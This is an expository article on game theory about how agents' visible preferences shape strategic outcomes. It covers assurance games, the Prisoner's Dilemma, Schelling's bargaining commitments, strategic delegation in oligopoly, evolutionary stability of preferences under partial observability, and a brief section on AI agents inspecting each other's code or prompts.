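# Visible preferences: what agents gain and lose when others can see their goals

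## What it means for an agent's goals to be visible

An agent's preferences are visible when others can observe or correctly infer its goals before deciding how to deal with it. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do, usually assumes that every player knows how the others rank the possible outcomes. Real agents often lack that knowledge, and whether they would be better off with it depends on the situation.

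In the first case, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. Each gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating alone. If one agent thinks the other will cooperate with probability q, it expects 3q from cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from defecting, so cooperating is better only if q is above 1/2. Neither agent gains by exploiting a cooperator, but if each suspects that the other would, both defect and get 1 each instead of 3. Seeing each other's goals clearly might have removed that suspicion.

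A buyer would pay up to 100 for a painting that its owner would sell for 60. If the owner can see the buyer's limit and name a final price, the price will be 100 and the buyer will gain nothing from the trade. An owner who had to guess the limit might ask for 80.

### The basic terms

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that describes what an agent wants. A material payoff is what the agent earns from an interaction, such as money, food or years out of prison. Agents often prefer the outcomes that earn them the most, but a generous agent may give up some earnings to increase someone else's. An agent's type is the set of facts about it, above all its preferences, that others may not know. The surplus is the total gain from making a deal compared with making no deal. In the painting example, the surplus is 40, whatever the price.

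A best response is the strategy that serves a player best given what the others do. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing only their own, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first tried out a game with this structure in 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The table compares a common version with the first case above, which is a type of game called an assurance game or stag hunt.

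| What happens | Payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Payoff in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| I defect, the other cooperates | 4 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| I cooperate, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's payoff is 1 higher if they defect, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The assurance game has two Nash equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) distinguishes two reasons for defecting: greed, the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Players have both reasons in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only fear in the assurance game.

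In an assurance game, the payoffs determine how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. In one version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two hunters get 4 each if they catch a stag together, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 in any case, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other hunter will do the same with probability above 3/4.

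The two games in the table can also be one game played by different types of agent. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for material payoffs, and one of them dislikes exploiting a cooperator, so that doing it lowers its utility by 2. Its payoff from exploiting falls from 4 to 2, and its utilities are then exactly those of the assurance game. An agent that cares only about earnings doesn't need to see the other's goals here, since defecting is its best response to every type. The agent that dislikes exploiting does need to see them, because it should cooperate with a partner that shares its scruples, provided it expects that partner to cooperate too, and defect against one that lacks them.

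### Goals, decision rules and past actions

An agent's goals are only one of the things others might see. They might also see the rule or reasoning the agent will use to choose an action based on its goals, or what it has already done.

Knowing what an agent wants is not enough to predict what it will choose. In the assurance game, two players can know each other's utilities perfectly and still both defect, because defecting is a best response to an expected defection. Decision theorists have also long disagreed about the Prisoner's Dilemma between near-copies. Suppose an agent with the payoffs in the table meets a partner whose reasoning is so similar that their choices match nine times in ten. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. It expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 from defecting, so it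 cooperates. An agent that follows causal decision theory reasons that its choice has no influence on its partner and that defecting earns 1 more either way, so it defects. The two agents behave differently despite having the same utility function and the same beliefs about the correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that each view still has committed defenders, so an observer who knows an agent's goals could not predict its choice by assuming that all competent agents reason alike.

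An agent also may not carry out a decision that others can see. The philosopher David Gauthier called an agent transparent if others can see its intentions completely, and people are perhaps "translucent" in this sense, since others often predict them well. But an agent that shows an intention to cooperate may still gain by dropping it once the other has relied on it. The other therefore needs a commitment, a restriction on the agent's own later choices that changes what others expect. The commitment must be credible, meaning that others have reason to believe it given the agent's incentives. Visible rules, unlike visible goals, can also be impossible to satisfy together. If one player's rule is to copy the other and the other's rule is to do the opposite of the first, no pair of actions satisfies both.

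Seeing an agent's past actions is different from seeing its goals. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help in return once the first harvest is in, so both work alone. A farmer who had already been helped would know it, but he still wouldn't return the help, because the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In an assurance game such as a stag hunt, seeing the first move does solve the problem. The second hunter will join a hunt that has already begun, and the first begins it because he foresees this, which he can do only if he knows what the second wants.

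Inferring an agent's goals from its actions is also unreliable. In Baumann's terms, an agent that defects once may be greedy or merely afraid, and a partner that treats a frightened agent as greedy will confirm its fears.

### Seeing some of the time and seeing imperfectly

Observability, written p, is the probability that an agent sees the other's preferences before acting. At p = 0 preferences are hidden, and at p = 1 everyone sees them. In between, an agent sometimes learns the other's true preferences and otherwise learns nothing. This differs from always receiving a noisy signal, which may be wrong, or a coarse signal, which is never wrong but groups several types together, as when a seller learns only that a buyer's limit is above 80.

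The difference affects behaviour even when average accuracy is the same. Suppose half of all partners always cooperate and half always defect, and the hunters need confidence above 3/4 to cooperate. One hunter has p = 0.2, so it sees its partner's type in 20% of meetings. If it guessed in the rest, it would be right about the type 60% of the time overall. Another hunter always gets a report on the type that is right 60% of the time. A favourable report raises this second hunter's confidence only from 0.5 to 0.6, so it never cooperates and gains nothing from the reports. The first hunter recognises a cooperator in one meeting out of ten and earns 4 there instead of 3.

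The same distinction matters in theories of how preferences evolve. Dekel and colleagues found in 2007 that even a strict equilibrium, in which anyone who deviates alone does worse, could lose its evolutionary stability (its resistance to small groups of newcomers with other preferences) if agents saw each other's preferences very rarely. *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences* (Pardo, 2015) traced this result to the assumption that what agents see is never mistaken. The published version, *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017), showed that if the signal agents receive about each other's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium stays stable however often the signal arrives. "Slight visibility" can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether it means that agents rarely see each other's preferences or that they see them very inaccurately.

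Agents can also send misleading signals on purpose. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) notes that results that assume observable preferences are vulnerable to mimics, agents that display a taste for cooperation and then defect on those who believe them. A single number p can't represent mimicry, because it measures how often an agent sees the truth, and a mimic succeeds when others wrongly believe they have seen it.

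### Why knowledge can hurt in a game

An agent that decides alone is never worse off, on average, for having better information. The statistician David Blackwell made this precise in the early 1950s by showing that adding noise to a signal, now called garbling, cannot raise such an agent's expected utility in any decision. The statistician Leonard Savage explained that a person can always ignore an observation and act as before. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, adds that the information must be free, the agent's preferences must not change, and its beliefs must take the form of exact probabilities. Wheeler argues that an agent whose uncertainty spans a range of probabilities can lose by learning even when it acts alone.

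When other players are present, the result fails for the simpler reason that they respond. Wheeler uses an example from the game theorist Martin Osborne. Two players do not know which of two equally likely states holds. Player 2 can choose a safe action or bet on one of the states. If Player 1 plays "bottom", the safe action gives her 2, a correct bet 3 and a wrong bet nothing. If he plays "top", her payoffs shrink to, for instance, 0.2, 0.3 and nothing. Player 1 always gets 1 from "top". From "bottom" he gets 2 if she plays safe and nothing if she bets. While neither knows the state, she plays safe, he plays "bottom", and each gets 2.

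Now suppose Player 2 learns the state. If she learns it in secret, she bets correctly against "bottom" and earns 3, which is 1 more than she earns without knowing the state, as Blackwell's result would suggest. If Player 1 knows that she has learned it, he can work out that she will bet, so he switches to "top". He then earns 1 and she earns 0.3, which is 1.7 less than she earns without knowing the state. Promising to play safe would not help her, because once she knows the state, a correct bet always earns her more.

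Seeing another agent's action can do the same damage. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) discusses two firms that sell the same good and choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and there are no production costs. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm chooses first and the other sees its choice, the leader produces 6 and earns 18, while the follower's best response is to produce 3 and earn 9, which is 7 less than it earns when it cannot see the leader's choice. The follower would like to ignore what it saw and produce 4, but Bertschinger and colleagues point out that it cannot credibly do so, and the leader knows this.

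A player who knows all the facts can end up worse off than one who knows little. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes a game in which two players decide whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be bad, middling or good. In the middling state, for example, each gets 0.75 if both invest, and a player who invests alone loses 0.25. Player 1 knows the state, and therefore every payoff. Player 2 sees only a signal that is negative in the bad state, positive in the good state and equally likely to be either in the middling state, and she does best to follow it. Player 1 cannot see her signal, so in the middling state he invests without knowing whether she will, and earns 0.25 on average. Player 2 earns 0.375 on average because she never invests alone. In the other two states they earn the same.

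Zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, are an exception. In these games, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) confirms in a very general setting. An agent can therefore never gain by letting its opponent see its preferences. Visibility can benefit an agent only if the parties have some interest in common, as the two agents in the assurance game do and as a buyer and seller do until they start to divide the surplus.

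### Why the question arises for AI agents

AI agents that trade, negotiate or share tasks can be open to inspection in ways that people are not. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that receive each other's source code before play begins. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) replaces code with strategies written in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets. Both arrangements expose an agent's decision rule, but a reader may still have to work out what goal the rule serves.

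Most access will be more limited than that. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent may be able to question another model without seeing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, or may know only that the two share a model family or a developer. They represent this partial transparency by giving each program a belief, which is a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. The program it actually faces determines that distribution. Under full transparency, the distribution puts all the probability on the true program. If the distribution is the same whatever program it faces, it reveals nothing. Knowing the model family gives a coarse signal about the other agent. A few test questions give a sample of its actions, from which its goals must still be inferred.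 Baumann expects agents with different models of their situation to find agreement harder, and notes that in adversarial settings they have reason to hide their private information.

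## How visible preferences change what others do

In the earlier example of two firms, the one that chose its output first made 6 units and earned 18, because its rival saw the large output and made only 3. A firm can get the same result without moving first if its rival can see that it is eager to sell. The rival then expects it to produce a lot and cuts its own output. The eager firm loses some profit by making more than the most profitable amount given its rival's output, but it can gain more than that from the rival's cut. An agent whose utility function differs from its material payoff can therefore end up with more of that payoff than an agent that pursues it directly.

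### Schelling's house buyer

The economist Thomas Schelling explored this kind of advantage in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) credits with a fundamental influence on game theory. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

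In the essay, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. If he just says he won't go higher, the seller has little reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and must take $16,000 or lose the sale. In the earlier example, the buyer of the painting lost the whole surplus because the owner could see his limit. The seller of the house can also see the buyer's limit, but the bet has lowered it from $20,000 to $16,000.

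The bet works only if the seller sees it and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling points out that the seller might offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. The seller might also have committed himself to accepting no less than $19,000. If each commits himself before learning of the other's commitment, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one.

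An agent's tastes or temperament can make its commitments credible, just as a bet can. In another of Schelling's examples, a stranger at the door threatens to stab himself unless he is given $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A bargainer can also use a representative with different incentives. After an accident, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver who wants to settle the claim, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases.

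### Two firms and an eager manager

In the same market, the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. A firm that cares only about profit does best by subtracting its rival's output from 12 and making half of the result, so two such firms make 4 units each, sell them at a price of 4, and earn 16 each.

Now suppose one firm's manager values each unit sold at 3 more than the money it brings in. Whatever the rival does, she makes 1.5 units more than a profit maximiser would. If the rival knows this, the only outcome in which both choose a best response is for her to make 6 units and the rival 3. The price falls to 3, and her firm earns 18 while the rival earns 9.

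If the rival cannot see what she wants and still makes 4, she makes 5.5. The price is then 2.5 and her firm earns 13.75, 2.25 less than under an ordinary manager. Her taste for selling lowers the firm's profit by itself, and can raise it only through the rival's response.

Observability p is the probability that the rival sees the manager's preferences. If the rival does not see them, it produces 4 units. Suppose the manager does not know whether the rival has seen them. If the owner can choose how eager the manager is, the manager's best output is (8 − 2p)/(2 − p), and the owner's highest expected profit is 16 + 2p²/(2 − p).

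| Observability p | Best output | Expected profit with the best degree of eagerness | Expected profit if the manager values each unit by an extra 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 13.75 |
| 0.1 | 4.11 | 16.01 | 14.06 |
| 0.5 | 4.67 | 16.33 | 15.51 |
| 0.9 | 5.64 | 17.47 | 17.42 |
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

Slight visibility is worth almost nothing because the gain grows with the square of p. A firm that makes 4 + d units, where d is small, loses d² if the rival does not react. If the rival reacts, it cuts its output by d/2, which raises the price by d/2 on about 4 units and brings in about 2d. The expected gain is roughly 2pd − d², which peaks at p² when d equals p. A taste that would be ideal under full visibility can also do harm when visibility is lower. A manager who places an extra value of 3 on each unit earns more than 16 for her firm only if p is above about 0.61.

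### When both sides do it

The rival's owner can hire an eager manager too. If everyone sees who runs each firm, and each owner chooses the best manager given the other's choice, both owners hire managers who place an extra value of 2.4 on each unit. Each firm then makes 4.8 units, the price falls to 2.4, and each firm earns only 11.52. As the table shows, neither owner would gain by switching back to an ordinary manager while the other kept an eager one.

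| Managers | My firm earns | The rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 16 | 16 |
| Mine eager, the rival's ordinary | 17.92 | 10.24 |
| Mine ordinary, the rival's eager | 10.24 | 17.92 |
| Both eager | 11.52 | 11.52 |

These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the owners choose preferences instead of actions. Customers benefit because they get more of the good at a lower price.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, derived this result for owners who care only about profit but can pay managers for a mix of profit and sales revenue. The owners choose the contracts simultaneously, and the managers see each other's contracts before choosing how much to produce. Paying for revenue makes a manager disregard part of the cost of production. For example, if the price were 22 minus total output and each unit cost 10 to make, the owners would put a weight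 of 0.76 on profit and 0.24 on revenue. Each manager would then treat a unit as if it cost 7.6, which has the same effect as placing an extra value of 2.4 on each unit, and each firm would again earn 11.52 instead of 16.

An owner could instead order the manager to make exactly 4 units. The rival could not influence such a manager, so its best choice would be to make 4 as well, and both firms would earn 16. Fershtman and Judd reply that owners usually write contracts before they know what demand will be, so they need managers who can adapt to it. A manager with that freedom will also adapt to what the rival's manager wants. Fershtman and Judd also argue that managers can learn each other's contracts, because the contracts stay in force long enough and each owner wants its own manager's incentives to be known.

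The distortion matters most when there are a few competitors. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it wants its manager to maximise profit. With two or three firms in the illustration, each owner chooses a manager who places an extra value of 2.4 on each unit. That extra value falls to about 1.07 with ten firms and about 0.12 with a hundred.

Each owner in this market would like its own manager's eagerness to be visible, but both firms would earn more if neither could see the other's preferences. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, worked out what happens if both firms see each other's preferences in a share p of meetings and neither does in the rest. Applied to the two firms here, their formula for the extra value that each manager puts on a unit becomes 24p/(9 + p). Each firm earns 16 when p is 0, about 13.96 when p is one half, and 11.52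 when p is 1.

### Price competition reverses the result

Firms that compete by setting prices do better with managers who are visibly reluctant to sell. In a second example, two firms with no costs sell similar but not identical goods. Each firm's sales equal 33 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both simply maximise profit, each charges 11, sells 22 units and earns 242.

If one manager dislikes each sale as if it cost 1.5, she sets a higher price. A rival that expects this raises its own price too, because it will lose fewer customers by doing so. She charges 11.8, the rival charges 11.2, and her firm earns 243.08. The rival earns more, 250.88, because it gains the customers she drives away. If the rival could not see her reluctance and still charged 11, she would charge 11.75 and her firm would earn about 240.9.

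When both owners choose their managers visibly, each picks one who treats a sale as costing 1.5. Both firms then charge 12 and earn 252, more than they would with ordinary managers, and their customers pay more. Fershtman and Judd proved the general version of this reversal. Sklivas (1987) likewise found that delegation makes firms more competitive when they choose quantities and closer to colluding when they choose prices.

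Whether an agent gains from a visible preference depends on how the other player responds. Economists call actions strategic substitutes if a player's best response to more of the other's action is to do less, as when firms choose quantities, and strategic complements if it is to do more, as when firms choose prices. An agent gains from a visible taste for doing more of something if the other player's response to that taste helps the agent. If that response would hurt the agent, it gains from a visible taste for doing less. Heifetz and colleagues proved this rule for symmetric two-player games with smooth payoffs and a single equilibrium.

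| What each side chooses | The other's best response if I do more | What it does to me if the other does more | Visible preference that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the same good | Less | Harms me | Eagerness to produce |
| Price of a similar good | More | Helps me | Eagerness to charge more |
| Work on a shared project, where one side's work replaces the other's | Less | Helps me | Reluctance to work |
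| Spending on a contest in which each side matches the other | More | Harms me | Reluctance to spend |

Concern for the other party follows the same pattern. Heifetz and colleagues also consider players who add a fraction of the other's payoff to their own, or subtract it. In their model, players with visible preferences settle on moderate altruism when their actions are strategic complements and on moderate spite when their actions are substitutes.

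How much the form of competition matters depends on which preferences the owners can choose. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, proved that if owners have enough control over managers' incentives, the result is the same whether firms set prices or quantities. With straight-line demand and constant costs, it is enough that owners can make managers care about the rival's profit. In the price-setting illustration, each owner would choose a manager who counts a third of the rival's profit as a gain. Each firm would charge about 12.4 and earn about 255, up from 242 with ordinary managers. If the same firms set quantities for the same customers, each would earn about 261 with ordinary managers, but each owner would choose a manager who counts a fifth of the rival's profit as a loss. Prices and profits would again be about 12.4 and 255.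 The owners choose opposite preferences in the two cases but end up with the same prices, which are better for the firms than ordinary price competition and worse than ordinary quantity competition.

### Why some distortion almost always pays

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed in *What to maximize if you must* that this result extends well beyond particular markets. In almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of distortion raises that player's material payoff if the other players can see the distorted preferences.

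Their proof compares two effects of a small distortion. The direct effect, from the change in the player's own action, is negligible because a small deviation from the best choice barely lowers the player's payoff. The indirect effect, from the change in what the others do, is usually not negligible. In the two-firm example, a firm that makes 4.1 units instead of 4 loses 0.01 if its rival does not react, but gains 0.195 if the rival sees what the firm wants and responds. The same reasoning applies to hired delegates, so in almost every such game a player can gain by visibly appointing someone whose preferences differ from its own.

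The theorem shows that a player benefits from distorting its preferences in only one direction, so if a little altruism helps the player, a little spite hurts it. The theorem assumes that only one player distorts its preferences, so everyone could still be worse off if all of them did.

The exceptions to "almost every" include some important games. In a zero-sum game, the opponent already chooses the action that hurts the player most, so a small shift in that action has a negligible effect on the player. The indirect effect therefore disappears as well, which fits the earlier point that an agent can never gain by letting such an opponent see its preferences. It also disappears when players have identical interests, because each already does what is best for the other.

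The proof also requires actions that can vary by small amounts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can only cooperate or defect, so a slight dislike of exploiting a cooperator doesn't change what a player does. With the payoffs given earlier, defecting against a cooperator remains the better choice until the dislike lowers the payoff from defecting by more than 1. Until then, the other player has no change in behaviour to respond to.

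Heifetz and colleagues assumed in their theorem that preferences are perfectly visible. They could not prove a general version for preferences that others see with some error, because such games typically have many equilibria that lie close together. In an example with only one equilibrium, they found that pure payoff maximisers still did not take over the population. Whether such preferences survive over the long run is a separate question from whether they benefit the agents who hold them in a single encounter.

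### Preferences that ignore small differences

The preferences described so far can make an agent choose a lower material payoff over a higher one. Halpern, Heller and Winter (2023), in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, studied a milder distortion. Their agents never prefer a lower payoff to a higher one, but they may treat all payoffs within a range as equally good, as a person might call any offer above some level "fair". Each player chooses how to group payoffs, sees the other's grouping, and then plays the game.

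Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the cooperator gets 0. If each can see that the other considers all payoffs of 10 or more equally good, neither has a reason to defect on a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If one player started to care about the difference between 10 and 11, the other would see the change, expect a defection and defect too, and the first player would get 1 instead of 10.

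Coarse preferences can also undo the damage eager managers do. In the market where the price is 12 minus total output, suppose each firm is visibly satisfied with any profit of 18 or more. Each can then make 3 units and earn 18, compared with 16 for ordinary profit maximisers and 11.52 for firms with eager managers. Either firm could earn 20.25 by making 4.5 units while the other still made 3, but it is equally satisfied with 18. If one became greedier and made 6 units, the other could no longer earn 18. It would then choose its most profitable response, 3 units, and the greedy firm would earn 18, no more than before.

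Halpern and colleagues proved that if neither player in such an equilibrium chooses its materially best response, each treats the other better than it would by choosing that response. The result covers games in which each player chooses a number, such as a price or a quantity, and always gains, or always loses, when the other chooses a higher one. It holds for strategic substitutes as well as complements, whereas hired managers who value extra sales treat rivals worse in games with substitutes. But if only one player has coarse preferences that affect its choice, that player also treats the other worse in games with substitutes. For example, a firm that visibly doesn't care how much it earns can keep making 6 units, and its rival can do no better than make 3.

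A player who sees no difference between payoffs of 10 and 11 has no reason to defect on a cooperator, but no reason to cooperate either. Every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when the players have coarse preferences, so two such players in the Prisoner's Dilemma may still both defect. Halpern and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated more when their actions were strategic complements, which fits their theory, though they acknowledge that other explanations are possible. They propose experiments in which players could tell each other before the game how they group payoffs.

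In an extension of the model, a player notices only with probability p that the other has switched to a different grouping, and otherwise plays as before. Most of the results hold at any p and the rest hold if p is high enough, but if p is close to 0, only equilibria of the original game remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who secretly becomes greedy and defects gets 11 if the partner fails to notice and 1 if the partner notices, for an average of 11 − 10p. This is more than the 10 from cooperating only if p is below 0.1. Even quite low visibility can support cooperation here, because a player gains only 1 by defecting unnoticed but loses 9 if the partner notices.

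## Which preferences last when others see them some of the time

A visible preference that benefits its holder in a single encounter may still die out if agents with other preferences earn more and become more common. Economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, to study which preferences last. In ordinary evolutionary game theory, each agent has a fixed strategy, and successful strategies spread. In the indirect approach, each agent instead has a utility function and chooses the action that maximizes it. That action earns the agent a material payoff. The preferences whose holders earn the highest payoffs then spread, either because offspring inherit them or because people copy those who do well.

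Gamba (2011) explains in *On the Evolution of Preferences* that agents quickly adjust their behaviour until they reach an equilibrium given the population's current preferences, and that the mix of preferences then changes slowly. Agents can therefore be perfectly rational in pursuing what they want and still die out because of what they want. For instance, people who dislike exploiting cooperators give up the extra payoff from defecting on them, so they will dwindle unless their dislike changes how others treat them or whom they meet.

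### The model of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya

Most later work starts from the model in *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007). Members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a symmetric two-player game. An agent can have any utility function over the game's outcomes, including one that always favors one action or one that is indifferent among all outcomes. When two agents meet, each sees the other's utility function with probability p. They know how common each utility function is in the population, and they play a Nash equilibrium given what they have seen.

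An outcome is stable in this model if some population that produces it meets two conditions. First, all its types must earn the same material payoff, so that none grows at another's expense. Second, when a small enough group of newcomers with any other utility function arrives, every incumbent type must earn at least as much as the newcomers in every equilibrium close to the old one. The second condition is strict because a single nearby equilibrium that favours the newcomers violates it.

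If preferences are never visible (p = 0), nobody can treat an agent differently because of them. All types face the same mix of actions, so an agent that maximises its material payoff does at least as well as any other. A stable outcome must therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. This result constrains behaviour more than motives, because an agent that loves defecting for its own sake earns as much in that game as one that wants money.

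Dekel and colleagues also proved that every strict equilibrium, even a bad one, is stable when preferences are hidden. The following coordination game has two strict equilibria.

| My choice | My payoff if the other chooses A | My payoff if the other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 |

If everyone chooses B, everyone earns 2, and an agent that chooses A on its own earns nothing. When preferences are hidden, a population can stay in this state indefinitely, even though its members would each earn 6 if they all chose A.

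### The secret handshake

If p is 1, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the population could not earn more by switching to another shared way of playing. The argument comes from a 1990 paper by the economist Arthur Robson, and *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) explains it with his metaphor of a secret handshake. A few newcomers who recognize each other by a sign enter a population that always chooses B. With incumbents they choose B and earn 2, like everyone else, but with each other they choose A and earn 6. They earn more on average than the incumbents, so they spread.

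In Robson's story, the incumbents don't notice the sign, whereas in the model of Dekel and colleagues they see that they are facing a newcomer but have no reason to act on it. They care only about outcomes, and the newcomer chooses B like anyone else.

The handshake can also work when agents rarely recognise each other. Suppose newcomers choose A when they recognise another newcomer and B otherwise. When two of them meet, both recognise each other with probability p² and earn 6. With probability p(1 − p), only the first recognises the second, chooses A alone and gets 0. With the same probability it is the other way round, and the first gets 5. Otherwise both choose B and get 2. A newcomer's average payoff with its own kind is

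6p² + 5p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + p + 3p².

This is more than 2 whenever p is above 0 (for example, 2.13 at p = 0.1). The outcome in which everyone chooses B is therefore stable when preferences are completely hidden, but any observability makes it unstable.

The newcomers succeed at such low values of p because they still do well as a pair when only one recognises the other, earning 5 between them, compared with 4 if both choose B. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting hare always yields 3, while hunting stag yields 4 each if both do it and nothing if only one does. When only one newcomer recognises the other in that game, the pair earns 3 in total, compared with 6 if both hunt hare. Newcomers who follow the same rule there average 3 − 3p + 4p² with each other, which exceeds the incumbents' 3 only if p is above 3/4.

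Newcomers who wanted material payoff would not behave this way at p = 0.1. A newcomer who recognised a partner would expect the partner to miss the sign nine times in ten, giving an expected payoff of 0.6 from A and 2.3 from B. The invaders in the argument can instead be agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, for whom any behaviour is a best response. This is enough for B to fail the stability test, but it is weak evidence that a real population would move away from B. *Equilibrium selection and the dynamic evolution of preferences* models the spread of types over time and finds that efficient strict equilibria remain stable. But it does not establish the converse, that stable outcomes must be efficient, because the results are indeterminate unless the model also specifies which equilibrium agents will select.

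### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is efficient but is not a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Some preferences make it stable when p is 1, but the dislike of exploiting cooperators from the first section, which turns the game into an assurance game, does not. Suppose all the incumbents have this dislike and a newcomer visibly cooperates only 60% of the time. An incumbent who meets the newcomer expects 1.8 in utility from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting, so it cooperates. The newcomer then earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, while incumbents earn 3 with each other, so the newcomers spread.

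The type that does sustain cooperation is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner is certain to cooperate, and strictly prefers to defect if there is any chance that its partner will defect. Two such agents can cooperate, since neither prefers to defect when the other is certain to cooperate. Incumbents always defect against a newcomer that defects even occasionally, so the newcomer can earn no more than 1 from them.

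Below p = 1, this type must choose an action when it sees nothing. It can cooperate as long as everyone else does. But if a few newcomers arrive who defect on incumbents and on anyone they don't recognise, an incumbent that sees nothing has a small chance of meeting one. Defecting is better against a defector and no worse against a cooperator, so the incumbent defects. Incumbents that recognise each other then defect too, because each knows the other may not have recognised it and may therefore defect. Cooperation breaks down throughout the population, however few the newcomers. If the newcomers cooperate when they recognise each other, they average 1 + 2p among themselves, while the incumbents get only 1.

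An agent with a strict preference for cooperating would keep cooperating despite a few defectors. But it would also tolerate some defection from a partner it can see, and a newcomer could exploit that tolerance, as in the 60% example. Cooperation is therefore stable only at p = 1. Mutual defection is unstable whenever p is above 0, because newcomers who earn 1 + 2p with each other can invade a population of defectors. The table shows which common behaviour is stable in each game.

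| Observability | Coordination game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | Everyone chooses A, or everyone chooses B | Everyone defects |
| Between 0 and 1 | Everyone chooses A | None |
| p = 1 | Everyone chooses A | Everyone cooperates |

An unstable outcome need not disappear at once, and when p is near 1, it may take an unusual set of newcomers to upset cooperation. For example, suppose incumbents keep cooperating with agents they don't recognise. An agent that always defects would then earn 4 from incumbents that failed to recognise it and 1 from those that did. Its average would be 4 − 3p, which is more than 3 only if p is below 1/3.

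### Deception as an evolving skill

All these results take p as given. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, called this the primary difficulty with the indirect approach. When a visible preference is useful as a commitment, mimics could do better by displaying it while caring only about material payoff, so evolution would favour them. Samuelson concluded that a proper model must let the signals evolve along with the preferences, and that then "all bets are off". Robson and Samuelson repeated the point in 2011, noting that a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes is itself a product of evolution, and that mimicry is common among animals.

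*Coevolution of deception and preferences*, by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, models agents who each have a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences, hides its own, and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. If it fails, or if the two have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium.

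Heller and Mohlin found that, apart from games with exact ties between payoffs, only efficient outcomes can be stable, however easy deception is. The most sophisticated agents cannot deceive each other, so they can use a version of the secret handshake among themselves. But an efficient outcome is stable only if the effective cost of deception is at least as large as the gain from defecting on a cooperator. This effective cost is the payoff an agent gives up to reach a higher level of sophistication, divided by its chance of fooling the least sophisticated agents, at whichever level makes this ratio smallest.

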